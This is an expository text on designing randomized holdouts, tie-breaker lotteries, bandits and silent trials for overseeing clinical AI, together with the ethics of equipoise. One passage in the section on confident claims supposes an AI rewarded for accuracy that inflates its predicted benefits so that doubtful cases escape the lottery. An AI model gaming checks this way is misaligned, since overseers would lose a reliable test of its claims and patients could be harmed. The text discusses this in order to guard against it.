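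The formula assumes that neither option looks better at the start. If the company expects one to be better, fewer people should get the other. Feit and Berman give the example of a retailer whose past tests suggested that mailing a catalog would usually pay for itself. They calculate that, with 100,000 customers, the best test would mail the catalog to 1,884 and withhold it from 588 before the company decides about the rest. This supports the common practice of withholding something that probably works from only a small group. A test that adjusts how many people get each option as results arrive can do slightly better, but is harder to run.

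*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) summarizes similar work in medicine. Manski and Tetenov ask how much expected loss doctors would tolerate from sometimes choosing the wrong treatment, rather than asking researchers for initial beliefs. They then make the trial large enough to keep the loss below that limit whatever the true effect is. If a hospital accepts an average loss of one percentage point and picks whichever arm does better, about 130 cases per arm are enough when success rates are near those in the example. The conventional calculation for a 5-point effect gave about 1,400.

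Small tests like these have two limitations for overseeing an AI. Feit and Berman say that other methods are needed when decision-makers want to avoid risk or when a bad choice has severe consequences, as in clinical trials. Also, a test large enough to choose well may be too small to check a claim. With 546 cases per arm, the 95% margin on the benefit is about 5.5 points either way. The hospital can reasonably adopt whichever option did better, but a regulator could not tell whether the AI's claimed 5-point benefit was real. The withheld group needs to be larger if the results have to convince someone who does not share the hospital's initial beliefs.

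### Why a risk score goes wrong when refitted on people it helped

Besides evaluating an AI, the withheld cases can supply data for updating it. Hospitals need to update risk scores because patients and treatments change, which gradually makes the old predictions less accurate (*drift*). Recent records are a flawed basis for refitting a score because they show what happened after doctors acted on the old one.

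Suppose a score correctly identifies 1,000 patients with a 10% risk of a complication. Doctors treat them, and only 4% have the complication. A new score fitted to these records will estimate a 4% risk for similar patients. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 8%, they will stop treating this group, and 60 more of every 1,000 will have the complication. A score fitted to those records will estimate a 10% risk again, and the hospital could alternate between treating these patients and leaving them untreated.

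Scotland's health service had to consider this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that while the team was developing the fourth version of the score, family doctors could already see the third and might have acted on it.

The same effect makes a good model look like it is failing. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that seemed correct was about 65% lower than the true share. A hospital might abandon such a model because the treatment its alerts prompted had prevented the outcomes it predicted.

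Random withholding avoids the problem, because nobody acts on the score in the withheld group. Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the records instead. Suppose the model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the alerts, 30 of those 100 would have had the complication, but doctors prevent 15 of these cases, so the alerts seem to be right only 15% of the time. If the hospital knows from other evidence that the model lowered the overall complication rate by 1.5 percentage points, it can divide that by the 10% of patients with alerts to get 15 points. Adding these to the observed 15% gives the correct figure of 30%.

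To find how much the model lowered the complication rate, the hospital needs to know the treatment's effect and how much more often doctors gave it once they had the model. In the simulations, this correction produced estimates close to the true accuracy. But estimating the treatment's effect from ordinary records requires assuming that the records include every relevant factor, which Ansari and colleagues acknowledge is untestable. The method also requires assuming that the model affects care only through its alerts. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) adds that medical practice keeps changing for other reasons, which limits what such causal models can do.

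A hospital could combine the two approaches by randomizing the treatment once to measure its effect, and using the correction from then on. This would work only while the treatment's effect stayed the same.

### The best size for updating a score

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, work out how many people to withhold a score from in order to refit it. Of N people, n receive care without the score. The hospital fits a new score to their outcomes and uses it for the other N − n. The total expected cost, measured for example in cases of a disease, is

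k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the expected cost per person without the score and k₂(n) is the cost per person with a score fitted to n people. Both can exclude costs that would occur even with a perfect score.

There is a single best size under fairly mild conditions. The cost k₁ must not depend on n. The cost k₂(n) must fall as n grows, but by less for each additional person. And a score fitted to enough people must be better than no score. The total cost then forms a curve with one lowest point, because its second derivative, k₂″(n)(N − n) − 2k₂′(n), is always positive. At the lowest point, the cost of withholding the score from one more person exactly equals what everyone else gains from the slightly better score:

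k₁ − k₂(n) = −k₂′(n) × (N − n)

For example, let N be 100,000. The holdout set has two additional cases of the disease per 100 people, or 0.02 per person. The others have 5/n additional cases per person because the score is imperfect.

| Holdout set | Cost in the holdout set | Cost among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 495 | 515 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 195 | 245 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 95 | 195 |
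| 10,000 | 200 | 45 | 245 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 20 | 420 |

The best size is √(5N / 0.02), which is 5,000. It grows with the square root of N, so with 400,000 people it would be 10,000. If N were below 250, even a score fitted to everyone would be worse than no score, so the hospital should not fit one.

The hospital doesn't need to find the best holdout size exactly, since halving or doubling it adds only 50 cases to the total. But if it is unsure, it should withhold the score from somewhat too many people rather than too few. A holdout set that is 4,000 people too small adds 320 cases, while one that is 15,000 too large adds 225. Feit and Berman found the same asymmetry in their website example.

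The hospital rarely knows the curve k₂(n) in advance. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues offer one method that assumes a formula for the curve and another that relies less on such an assumption. If accuracy improves in sudden jumps, the condition on k₂(n) fails and the total cost may have several low points.

The square-root rule requires the loss from an imperfect score to shrink as fast as 1/n. If the loss shrinks only as 1/√n, the best size grows as N^(2/3), so eight times as many people require a holdout set four times as large. In a 2023 version of their paper, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen holdout set, total losses grow no faster than N^(2/3). The alternatives they consider, such as never updating the score or refitting it on people it has already influenced, leave an error that does not shrink as N grows, so losses grow in proportion to N. For example, if an outdated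 score leads to a loss of 0.01 cases per person, the total is 1,000 cases among 100,000 people and 4,000 among 400,000. With the best holdout set in the example above, the losses are 195 and 395.

This comparison assumes that the holdout set is random, that its outcomes arrive before the hospital needs the new score, and that the population then stays stable until the next update. It also assumes that the alternatives leave a lasting error. A causal correction would not leave one if all its assumptions were true, but the hospital could not confirm that they were.

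Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to the ASPRE score, which estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors can offer aspirin to women at high risk. They found that a holdout set of about 10,000 women would minimize the number of pre-eclampsia cases over time. A hospital with 5,000 births a year would have to withhold the score from everyone for two years, so updating the score this way is more realistic for a region or a country. The calculation does not settle whether it is ethical to withhold the score from those women.

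Each update requires a new holdout set, so updating more often has a downside. In the example with 100,000 people, suppose the hospital updates the score twice, once for each half of the population. The best holdout set for each half is about 3,500 people, and the total loss rises from 195 to 273 cases. The second update is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 78 cases that drift would otherwise cause.

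*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found no average benefit from retraining a model every three months rather than every six. Researchers trained the model on emergency department records from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. On average, it ranked a patient who was admitted above one who was not 87.5% of the time without retraining, 89.3% with retraining every six months and 89.2% with retraining every three months. The model deteriorated mostly between 2020 and 2022, so a fixed schedule would have updated it too often in some years and perhaps too late in others. A hospital could instead keep a small withheld group at all times to watch for drift, and enlarge it only when the score needs refitting.

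## Spending the exploration budget where it buys most

Two lotteries that withhold a drug from the same number of patients can prevent very different numbers of recoveries, because patients who would barely benefit from the drug lose little by going without it. A hospital can therefore get more evidence for the same harm by randomizing the patients with the least to lose. It can also assign fewer patients to an arm as results suggest it is worse, or use chance variation already present in its ordinary procedures as evidence.

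### Randomizing only the near-ties

Suppose an AI predicts how much a drug will change the chance of recovery for each of 10,000 patients. The predictions run evenly from −20 to +20 percentage points, and the hospital gives the drug when the prediction is positive. If the hospital instead flipped a coin for every patient, about 5,000 would get the option predicted to be worse. If the predictions are right, those patients would lose 10 points each on average, or 500 recoveries in all. If the hospital flipped a coin only for the 5,000 patients with predictions between −10 and +10, about 2,500 would get the worse option and lose 5 points each on average, or 125 recoveries in all. Randomizing half as many patients cuts the loss by three-quarters because the patients no longer randomized are those for whom the wrong choice would do the most harm.

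Statisticians call this a *tie-breaker design*. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, mention a study of college aid in Nebraska in which the top-ranked students received aid, the bottom-ranked did not, and a lottery decided for those in the middle. They show that if the lottery covers the middle share Δ of cases, its precision is proportional to 1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²) and its loss to Δ², assuming that half of the people get the treatment and that the outcome changes linearly with the score in each arm.

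| Share of cases in the lottery | Precision, relative to randomizing everyone | Loss, relative to randomizing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 25% | 34% | 6% |
| 50% | 58% | 25% |
| 75% | 86% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Precision here is the inverse of the variance, so with 58% of the precision, the margin of error is about a third wider. Owen and Varian suggest that an organization unable to put a value on future evidence should choose the smallest lottery that reaches a set precision. For example, getting 80% of the full precision means randomizing the middle 70% of cases, at 48% of the full loss.

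The evidence in the first row depends on the assumption that the lines are straight. Without a lottery, everyone with a high score is treated, so the analyst has to estimate their untreated outcomes by extending the line from people with low scores. When Owen and Varian allowed the lines to curve, the variance without a lottery could be orders of magnitude larger than in a full trial.

Lotteries of this kind also suit programs with too few places. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) tested several such lotteries on Swiss unemployment records and US census data, with places for 10%, 25% or 50% of people, and reported that the loss from randomizing was often minimal.

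When an organization can treat fewer than half of the cases, or the scores are lopsided, a coin flip for the middle scores is no longer the best design. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) proves that an optimal design then needs only two treatment probabilities, a lower one for everyone below some score and a higher one for everyone above it. The proof assumes that a higher score must never reduce a person's chance of treatment.

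### Checking the confident claims

A lottery limited to near-ties produces no direct evidence about the AI's confident predictions, where errors do the most harm. Suppose the AI predicts a benefit of at least 15 points for 500 patients a year, but the drug in fact lowers their recovery rate by 10 points. Following the AI would mean 50 fewer recoveries a year, and none of these patients would enter the lottery. The lottery can reveal only the opposite mistake, in which the AI rates two options as equal when one is much better.

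The AI's predictions also determine which cases get checked. A predicted difference of zero may mean that the AI has good evidence that the options are equal, or that it has hardly any evidence. In the second case, the coin flip could lose far more than 5 points of benefit per patient. An AI rewarded for accuracy could again keep doubtful cases out of the lottery, here by predicting a benefit of 12 points instead of 5. The hospital can make this harder by using a second model, or doctors' ratings, to pick the near-ties.

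A more complete remedy is a *probability floor*, which gives every patient a small minimum chance of each arm unless doctors have excluded that patient beforehand. The table below compares four lotteries for the 10,000 patients, assuming that the AI's predictions are right and that recovery rates are near 50%.

| Lottery | Recoveries lost | 95% margin, cases with even odds | 95% margin, 2,500 patients with the largest predicted benefit |
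|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds for everyone | 500 | ± 2.0 points | ± 3.9 points |
| Even odds for the middle half, no lottery elsewhere | 125 | ± 2.8 points | no evidence |
| Even odds for the middle half, 2% floor elsewhere | 140 | ± 2.8 points | ± 14 points |
| Even odds for the middle quarter, 10% floor elsewhere | 125 | ± 3.9 points | ± 6.5 points |

The 2% floor adds only 15 lost recoveries, but it withholds the drug from 50 of the 2,500 patients with the largest predicted benefit. The AI predicts an average benefit of 15 points for this group, which is barely distinguishable from no benefit when the margin of error is 14 points. The last lottery loses no more recoveries than the second and gives a usable check of the AI's confident predictions, but its margin of error on the near-ties is wider. An overseer who worries mainly about confident errors should prefer it.

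Owen and Varian point out another advantage of a floor. When every case has some chance of each arm, the analyst can rely on the randomization instead of the straight lines. The excluded cases remain unchecked, so the hospital should report how many of the AI's confident claims fall among them.

### Letting the assignment follow the results

A fixed lottery keeps sending patients to the worse arm after the results have shown which arm that is. A *bandit algorithm* changes the assignment probabilities as outcomes arrive. (The name comes from a gambler trying to find out which slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", pays best.) One common version, Thompson sampling, estimates how likely each arm is to be the best after each batch of results, and assigns patients to that arm with the same probability. *Machine learning methods re-engineer how we design* gives the example of an arm with a 30% chance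 of being the best, which receives 30% of the next batch.

A bandit protects a hospital that would otherwise give most cases the worse option. Suppose the hospital withholds the AI's advice from 100 of 10,000 cases, and the advice turns out to lower the success rate by 5 points. The other 9,900 cases will have 495 fewer successes than they would have had without the advice. A bandit would have withheld the advice from most of those cases, provided that outcomes arrived quickly enough to guide the next assignments. Owen and Varian decided against bandits because outcomes such as later sales or success at college take too long to arrive.

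Simchi-Levi and Wang (2025), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove that there is a limit to what such algorithms can save. Regret is the outcome lost by not always using the best arm, and the error is the expected distance between the estimated and the true average effect. Whatever the assignment rule and method of estimation, in the worst case

error × √regret ≥ a constant

With two arms, the regret is the gap between them multiplied by the number of cases in the worse arm. The error in that arm's average shrinks with the square root of that number. Using the worse arm less lowers the regret but raises the error, and their product can't fall below a certain level.

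Simchi-Levi and Wang also give an algorithm that reaches the limit, apart from constants and logarithms. It keeps both arms in regular use until one is clearly behind. It then goes on assigning the losing arm with a probability that falls in proportion to 1/t^α, where t is the number of the case. The setting α determines how fast exploration fades. For 10,000 cases, the orders of magnitude are:

| α | Regret | Error |
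|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 0.1 |

Reducing the error from the order of 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times the regret. These figures leave out the constants, so a hospital can't use them as a budget. For example, if the advice raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, randomizing 10,000 cases at even odds loses 250 successes rather than 10,000. With a fixed withheld group, the error is also inversely proportional to the square root of the regret. Once a hospital knows which arm is better, a bandit can't measure the other arm with much less regret than a fixed lottery can.

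The proof assumes a gap of constant size between the arms. The inequality behind it also shows why exploration loses less when the arms are nearly tied. The smallest possible error is proportional to √(gap/regret), so a smaller gap allows a smaller error for the same regret. A loss of 50 successes allows 1,000 withheld cases if the arms differ by 5 percentage points, and 5,000 if they differ by one.

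The limit applies to measuring an effect, but finding the best arm can take much less exploration. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) studies experiments that end by giving everyone who is left the same arm. Standard Thompson sampling is slow to reach that point because it soon assigns nearly all cases to the leading arm. A modified version assigns the leader only part of the time and otherwise tries a plausible challenger. In a simulation with six arms and 100 million people, this greatly shortened the experiment and hardly changed the total regret. Qin and Russo warn that their theory doesn't suit small populations, expensive experiments or arms that are almost impossible to tell apart, and a single hospital could easily face all three.

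The same trade-off applies to an overseer who can't see the outcomes. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) shows that an outsider can estimate how good each arm is just by watching which arms a learning algorithm chooses over time. With two arms, the outsider's smallest possible error is inversely proportional to the square root of the algorithm's regret, so sending fewer cases to the worse arm limits how accurate the outsider's estimates can be.

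### Why plain averages come out too low

Results from a bandit need a different analysis from those of a fixed lottery. Suppose an arm has a true success rate of 50%. The algorithm tries it on two patients, drops it if it fails for both, and otherwise gives it to eight more. It fails for both a quarter of the time, and the recorded success rate then stays at 0%. In the remaining runs, the recorded rate averages 53%. The average over all runs is 0.25 × 0% + 0.75 × 53%, or 40%, which is 10 points below the true rate.

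*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that common bandit algorithms bias each arm's average downward. When an arm has unlucky early results, the algorithm stops trying it and its average stays too low, while lucky early results lead to more cases, which pull the average back towards the truth. The paper's simulations show larger bias in arms with less chance of being tried again. In a hospital, if the algorithm has nearly stopped withholding advice, the group treated without it tends to look worse than it is, which exaggerates the benefit of the advice.

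*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the size of the bias for "index" algorithms, which score every arm and pick the highest. It also calculates how far the bias shifts the Z-statistic, which analysts use to test for an effect. The results require the algorithm to be stable, which roughly means that the number of cases each arm receives is predictable in the long run.

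Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias as long as every arm's probability of being chosen stays above zero. Many index algorithms fail this condition because they always choose the top-scoring arm. Thompson sampling can fail it in practice because an arm's chance can fall to 0.1% or less.

The simplest repair is again a floor on each arm's probability. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) proposes a related repair, the Mixture Adaptive Design, which combines the bandit with an ordinary coin flip. If the software flips the coin for 10% of cases and follows the bandit for the rest, an arm that the bandit no longer chooses still receives 5% of cases. If the share of coin flips follows a suitable schedule over time, the confidence intervals remain valid in large samples however often the analyst looks at the data, and they shrink towards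 zero width for nearly any bandit.

Mobile-health trials have used floors. Oralytics, a trial of phone prompts to encourage toothbrushing, let a learning algorithm decide twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt, but kept the probability of sending between 20% and 80%. The table compares three floors with a fixed 50–50 lottery, assuming that the algorithm always uses the most extreme probability allowed and that outcomes are equally variable in both arms.

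| Floor | Cases in the worse arm, relative to a 50–50 lottery | Precision, relative to a 50–50 lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 20% | 36% |
| 5% | 10% | 19% |

A 20% floor suits a reminder because a missed or unnecessary one does little harm. For a drug that might save a life, a hospital would need a much lower floor and a longer trial.

### When cases affect one another or effects differ

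In *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference*, Zhang and Wang (2024) extend the limit on error and regret to situations closer to a hospital's, where treating one patient can affect another, for example because they compete for beds. The algorithm must then choose among combinations of assignments, and with two options for each of 30 patients there are more than a billion. Zhang and Wang reduce the number of choices by grouping combinations that expose patients to similar conditions. They prove that the constant in the limit grows with the square root of the number of groups, so quadrupling the number of groups doubles the smallest possible error for the same regret. Their algorithm tries all the groups equally in a first stage and minimizes regret in a second, and their proof doesn't require a gap of constant size.

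*Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that outcomes follow a fixed distribution, which would fail if patients became sicker every winter. It also provides intervals that allow continuous monitoring, so an overseer can check the evidence at any time and stop when it is sufficient.

Some interventions combine several actions, such as a drug, a scan and an early follow-up. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) studies an algorithm that chooses such combinations, making a slowly shrinking share of its choices uniformly at random. It finds that observing a separate result for each action, instead of one total for the combination, makes the estimates more accurate while regret stays of the same order. A hospital may therefore be able to improve its evidence by recording the result of each action, without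 withholding any of them from more patients.

An overseer may also want to know how the effect differs between kinds of patients. *Beyond ATE* (2025) derives a similar limit for these finer estimates, and finds a point at which giving up more accuracy no longer reduces regret. A bandit that cuts exploration past that point makes the evidence worse without helping any patients. These results all describe how error and regret change with the number of cases, so a hospital would still have to simulate its own lottery to find the actual numbers.

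### Using chance that already exists

Some evidence requires no new randomization. Many courts assign cases to judges by rotation, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80% of defendants and a strict one releases 60%. Of all the defendants assigned to each, 20% of the lenient judge's and 16% of the strict judge's fail to appear in court. The extra 20 points of releases led to 4 more points of missed appearances, so about one in five of the defendants on whom the judges differ would miss court if released. If an AI predicted 40% for that group, the court records would suggest its estimate was too high.

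This calculation requires that the rotation be as good as random, that the judge affect appearances only through the decision to release, and that the strict judge never release someone whom the lenient judge would detain. The second condition fails if, for instance, lenient judges also send more reminders. The result does not measure the effect of release on defendants whom both judges would treat alike.

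Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same variation in their work on selective labels. They started with defendants who had known outcomes because the most lenient judges had released them, and let an algorithm choose which of them to detain until its release rate matched that of a stricter judge. They could then compare the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter judge's.

Treatment thresholds can also provide evidence of what would have happened otherwise. If a hospital treats everyone with a risk score above 80, patients who score 79 and 81 are nearly alike but receive different care. Comparing them assumes that nothing else changes at 80 and that staff don't raise scores past 80 to get patients treated. This is a tie-breaker design without random assignment for the middle scores. As *A Note on Doubly Robust Estimator in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) explains, it reveals the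 effect only at the cutoff unless the analyst makes further assumptions, so it can't by itself test a claim about patients who score 95.

A hospital group that can't install an AI at all 20 of its sites at once can randomize the order. The sites still waiting then serve as a control group at almost no extra loss, as long as what happens at one site doesn't affect another. If managers choose the order instead, the analyst has to assume that early and late sites would have changed in the same way without the AI, which is doubtful if the best-run sites go first. The comparison ends when the last site gets the AI, so outcomes that take a long time to appear may come too late to compare.

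Two models that are equally accurate overall can make different predictions about the same person, so the prediction a person gets is partly a matter of chance. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, with a sample of 19,545, that randomized which of several such predictions admissions staff saw at a selective US college. The more favorable predictions hardly changed the decisions. That is reassuring for applicants, but randomization that hardly changes decisions can reveal very little about their effects, even if it sacrifices no overall accuracy.

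### Reusing one trial for later models

Developers update AI models far more often than hospitals can run trials. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how a trial of earlier models can narrow the range of possible effects of a new one. The paper considers trials that randomly assign groups of users, such as hospitals, to different models or to no model. A model that raises alerts about patients always gives the same output for the same data, so some kinds of patients may never have received an alert in any arm of the trial.

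The method makes three main assumptions. First, when two models give the same output, the more accurate one never leads to worse outcomes, which is plausible because clinicians trust it more. Second, when a model raises no alert, clinicians act as they would without the model. Third, outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, such as death and survival.

Suppose a trial compared an old model with no model, and the hospital now has a more accurate one. Of 1,000 patients, the new model would raise no alert for 600. In the trial, 90% of patients like these survived without an alert, which gives 540 survivors. The new model would raise an alert for 300 patients whom the old model also flagged. In the trial, 70% of such patients survived, so with the more accurate model at least 210 should survive, and at most all 300. The last 100 patients would also get an alert, but nobody like them got one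 in the trial, so anywhere from 0 to 100 might survive. Overall survival under the new model is between 75% and 94%.

Much of that range exists because the trial tested only one model. If the trial had included a third arm with a model more accurate than the new one, and 74% of the 300 had survived in that arm, the upper limit would fall to about 86%. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several reasonable models that flag different patients and differ in accuracy.

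With several models, researchers can also test the assumptions. The first is false if patients for whom two models give the same output do worse under the more accurate model. The second is false if patients without an alert fare differently from similar patients in hospitals with no model, perhaps because clinicians take the lack of an alert as a sign that all is well. Even if the assumptions pass these tests, they may not hold for the next model.

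Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which update to adopt. In a simulation by Chen and Oberst, one new model predicted disease correctly 62.5% of the time and another only 47.5%, but 48% of patients survived under the first and 71% under the second. The first raised alerts about the most obviously sick patients, whom clinicians were already watching, while the second flagged patients whom an alert could help. An exact calculation from the trial's arms would put survival under the second model at no less than about 70%, compared with 57% under the better of the two models tested in the trial, so the hospital could choose the second model without another trial.

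The limits are often wide, and they describe only the kinds of patients who were in the trial. Chen and Oberst also reduce a model's performance to a single number, which can hide that a model got worse for one group while improving overall. A trial that randomizes the treatment leaves fewer gaps. Randomizing the alerts would fill the gaps too, but they warn that random alerts would undermine clinicians' trust. A hospital that wants a probability floor should therefore apply it to the treatment or to withholding genuine alerts, and should never send false ones.

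## When leaving a consequential decision to chance is ethical

A doctor owes each patient the treatment the doctor believes is best, and a judge owes each defendant a decision on the merits. Random assignment is made without regard to either. A patient might be assigned to go without a drug that the AI recommends and the doctor agrees is needed. The usual justification for random assignment is *equipoise*, which is uncertainty about which option is better. Under equipoise, nobody knowingly gives a patient the worse option. But ethicists disagree about whose uncertainty counts, and some deny that random assignment requires equipoise at all.

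### Whose uncertainty counts

The legal scholar Charles Fried introduced the idea of equipoise in 1974. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) summarizes his version as requiring that a doctor offer a patient a place in a trial only if the doctor is genuinely uncertain which treatment is preferable.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argues that this kind of uncertainty is too fragile if it requires the evidence for the two arms to balance exactly, which he calls *theoretical equipoise*. Suppose an AI claims that a drug adds 20 points to the recovery rate. A doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is right and an 80% chance that the drug subtracts 5 points. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, so the doctor is in equipoise. If one encouraging case raises the 20% to 21%, the drug has an expected advantage of a quarter of a point, and the doctor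 can no longer ethically enroll anyone. Freedman points out that the first pair of patients in a trial contributes as much evidence as the last, so a doctor who worries about equipoise near the end should have worried from the beginning.

His alternative is *clinical equipoise*, which exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about the preferred treatment, or would disagree once they heard of a new one. A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment may still enroll patients in the trial, as long as colleagues the doctor considers competent prefer the other. Freedman argues that medical standards are social, because doctors are licensed for mastering knowledge the profession has validated, and courts judge malpractice by what other doctors do. He concludes that a preference that could not convince colleagues has no ethical weight. A doctor with a firm preference may still have to tell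 the patient about it.

Freedman adds that the trial must be able to settle the disagreement, which rules out some very small trials. Withholding a drug from ten patients, for example, puts them at risk without producing a result that would change anyone's mind.

### Research ethics without equipoise

Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, argue that equipoise conflates two principles: that a trial should address a question whose answer is unknown, and that no participant should get a treatment known to be inferior. A trial of a new antidepressant against a placebo can satisfy the first and violate the second, because nobody knows whether the new drug works, but the placebo group goes without older drugs that do. Miller and Brody think some trials like this are acceptable. A hospital could face the same situation if it compared a new AI with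 unaided doctors after an older AI had proved helpful.

They also argue that clinical equipoise gives a strange picture of medical care, since no good doctor would choose a patient's drug by tossing a coin or hand it over without knowing what it was. If trials had to follow the ethics of treatment, randomization would never be allowed. They conclude that research, which aims to help future patients, has its own ethics. It may expose participants to limited risks if the knowledge is valuable enough, but it must not exploit them. Avoiding exploitation requires, among other things, a sound design, fair selection of participants, independent review and consent.

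The objection to choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss applies to randomizing the drug itself, but much less to randomizing whether the doctor sees the AI's recommendation. In the second case, the doctor still examines every patient and chooses every treatment.

The philosopher Alex London has tried to keep a test like Freedman's without basing it on the special duties of doctors. He imagines a patient whose two specialists are each certain but recommend opposite treatments. The patient has no reason to trust one over the other and could reasonably pick a specialist at random, so London thinks it would be paternalistic to forbid a trial that picks the treatment at random. In his view, a trial may assign a treatment to a patient if at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend it for that patient. Experts might disagree about a drug in general but agree that it is wrong for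 someone with failing kidneys, in which case the trial must not randomize that person.

For research procedures that offer participants no benefit, such as extra scans, London limits the risk to what society accepts in comparable activities, and suggests volunteer firefighting as a possible comparison. He bases both rules on equal regard for the basic interests of participants and everyone else. This reasoning extends more easily to officials, who do not have a doctor's duty to act in one person's interest. A court could withhold an AI's advice about defendants on whom experienced judges disagree, but it could not randomly detain someone whom all of them would release.

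### What a confident AI changes

Suppose an AI recommends a drug for a patient with 95% confidence. By Fried's standard, this ends equipoise if it gives the doctor a preference, which it might even if the doctor trusts the AI only slightly. By Freedman's standard, the AI's confidence doesn't affect equipoise until experts have evidence that patients do better when doctors follow its confident recommendations. The experts disagree about whether the AI is reliable, and its confidence can't settle that. But if the AI identifies something doctors can check, such as an allergy they had overlooked, they can exclude the patient before the draw because of the allergy, regardless of the AI's confidence.

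A good validation score is better evidence than confidence, but it may not be enough. Genin and Grote's *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* notes that most studies of medical AI use old records and measure stand-ins for the outcomes that matter to patients. Scores can mislead, as sepsis warning systems show. *Transforming sepsis management*, by Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), reviews several of these systems by how often they rank a patient with sepsis above one without it. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time, and the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals adopted, did so only 63% of the time in an independent test. A system called TREWS scored 97% on its developers' data and 88% in later use, but only about 27% of its alerts were correct. Patients got treatment sooner when staff confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, but the evaluation had no comparison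 group without the system. Experts could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the alerts save lives.

Trials of other AI systems are only weak evidence about a new one. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 trials (81%) reported positive results on their main measure. The trials focused on medical imaging, so they provide little evidence about an AI that recommends drugs. A doctor who still took 81% as the chance that any new AI works would never be in theoretical equipoise about one.

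The question is harder when an AI is better than experts on average but nobody can check its answer for the patient at hand. Suppose an AI and a group of specialists judge whether infections are bacterial, and a slow laboratory test later shows who was right. The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, the specialists are right in 70, and they disagree in 30. Exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so the AI is right in 20 of the 30 and the specialists in 10. A specialist who knows this record should expect the AI to be right two times out of three when they disagree, even if nobody can check the case, and that is enough to end equipoise in an ordinary disagreement.

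The two-thirds figure is an average, though. Specialists may do better than the AI when they have noticed something not in its data, such as a patient's recent travel. If there are too few such cases to show whether the specialists or the AI is usually right, experts can reasonably disagree about them, and a lottery restricted to those cases could still be ethical.

### Warnings that nobody sees

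A hospital can test an AI without letting anyone use it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* describes *shadow mode*, in which the AI processes real patients' data during normal care, but its output stays out of the medical record and does not influence decisions. *The silent trial* presents this as a step between developing an AI and using it in the clinic. Shadow mode can show how accurate the AI's warnings are, but not whether acting on them would help. Ethics boards can usually review it more quickly, since nobody's care changes.

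The AI may correctly warn that a patient is in danger while the staff who could help know nothing about it. This can also happen when a lottery withholds the AI's advice in some cases. A hospital could avoid having unread warnings by not calculating the scores, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose for women in the holdout set of their pre-eclampsia score. But this makes little difference to the patient. Freedman compares doctors who agree not to look at a trial's early results with doctors who fail to call the laboratory for a patient's test results. The comparison also fits a hospital that doesn't calculate a score it could produce in a second.

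How wrong it is to withhold a warning depends on how useful the warning is. If 27% of alerts are correct, passing on 100 of them means 73 false alarms, some of which will lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics. *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* discusses a similar choice about experimental tests of whether unresponsive patients are conscious. It describes a strong case for telling families and doctors the results, with counseling, especially if they could affect treatment. But sharing uncertain results can confuse people, give them false hope or despair, and distort the study. Patients may also prefer not to know some things, an issue that *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* raises for AI that reads heart tracings and may find risks unrelated to the reason for the test.

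These arguments become weaker once a silent trial has shown that the warnings are accurate, so the hospital should set an end date before the trial starts. It should also decide which warnings clinicians will see even during the trial, such as one about a prescribed dose that any doctor would recognize as lethal. In a lottery, a clinician outside the study could check for these before the draw.

### Withholding a score that is known to help

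*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* explains why equipoise can't justify a holdout set for updating a risk score that works. Once the score has been shown to help patients, experts are no longer uncertain about it, and if it doesn't help them, the hospital has no reason to use it. Equipoise could exist only when the score is new.

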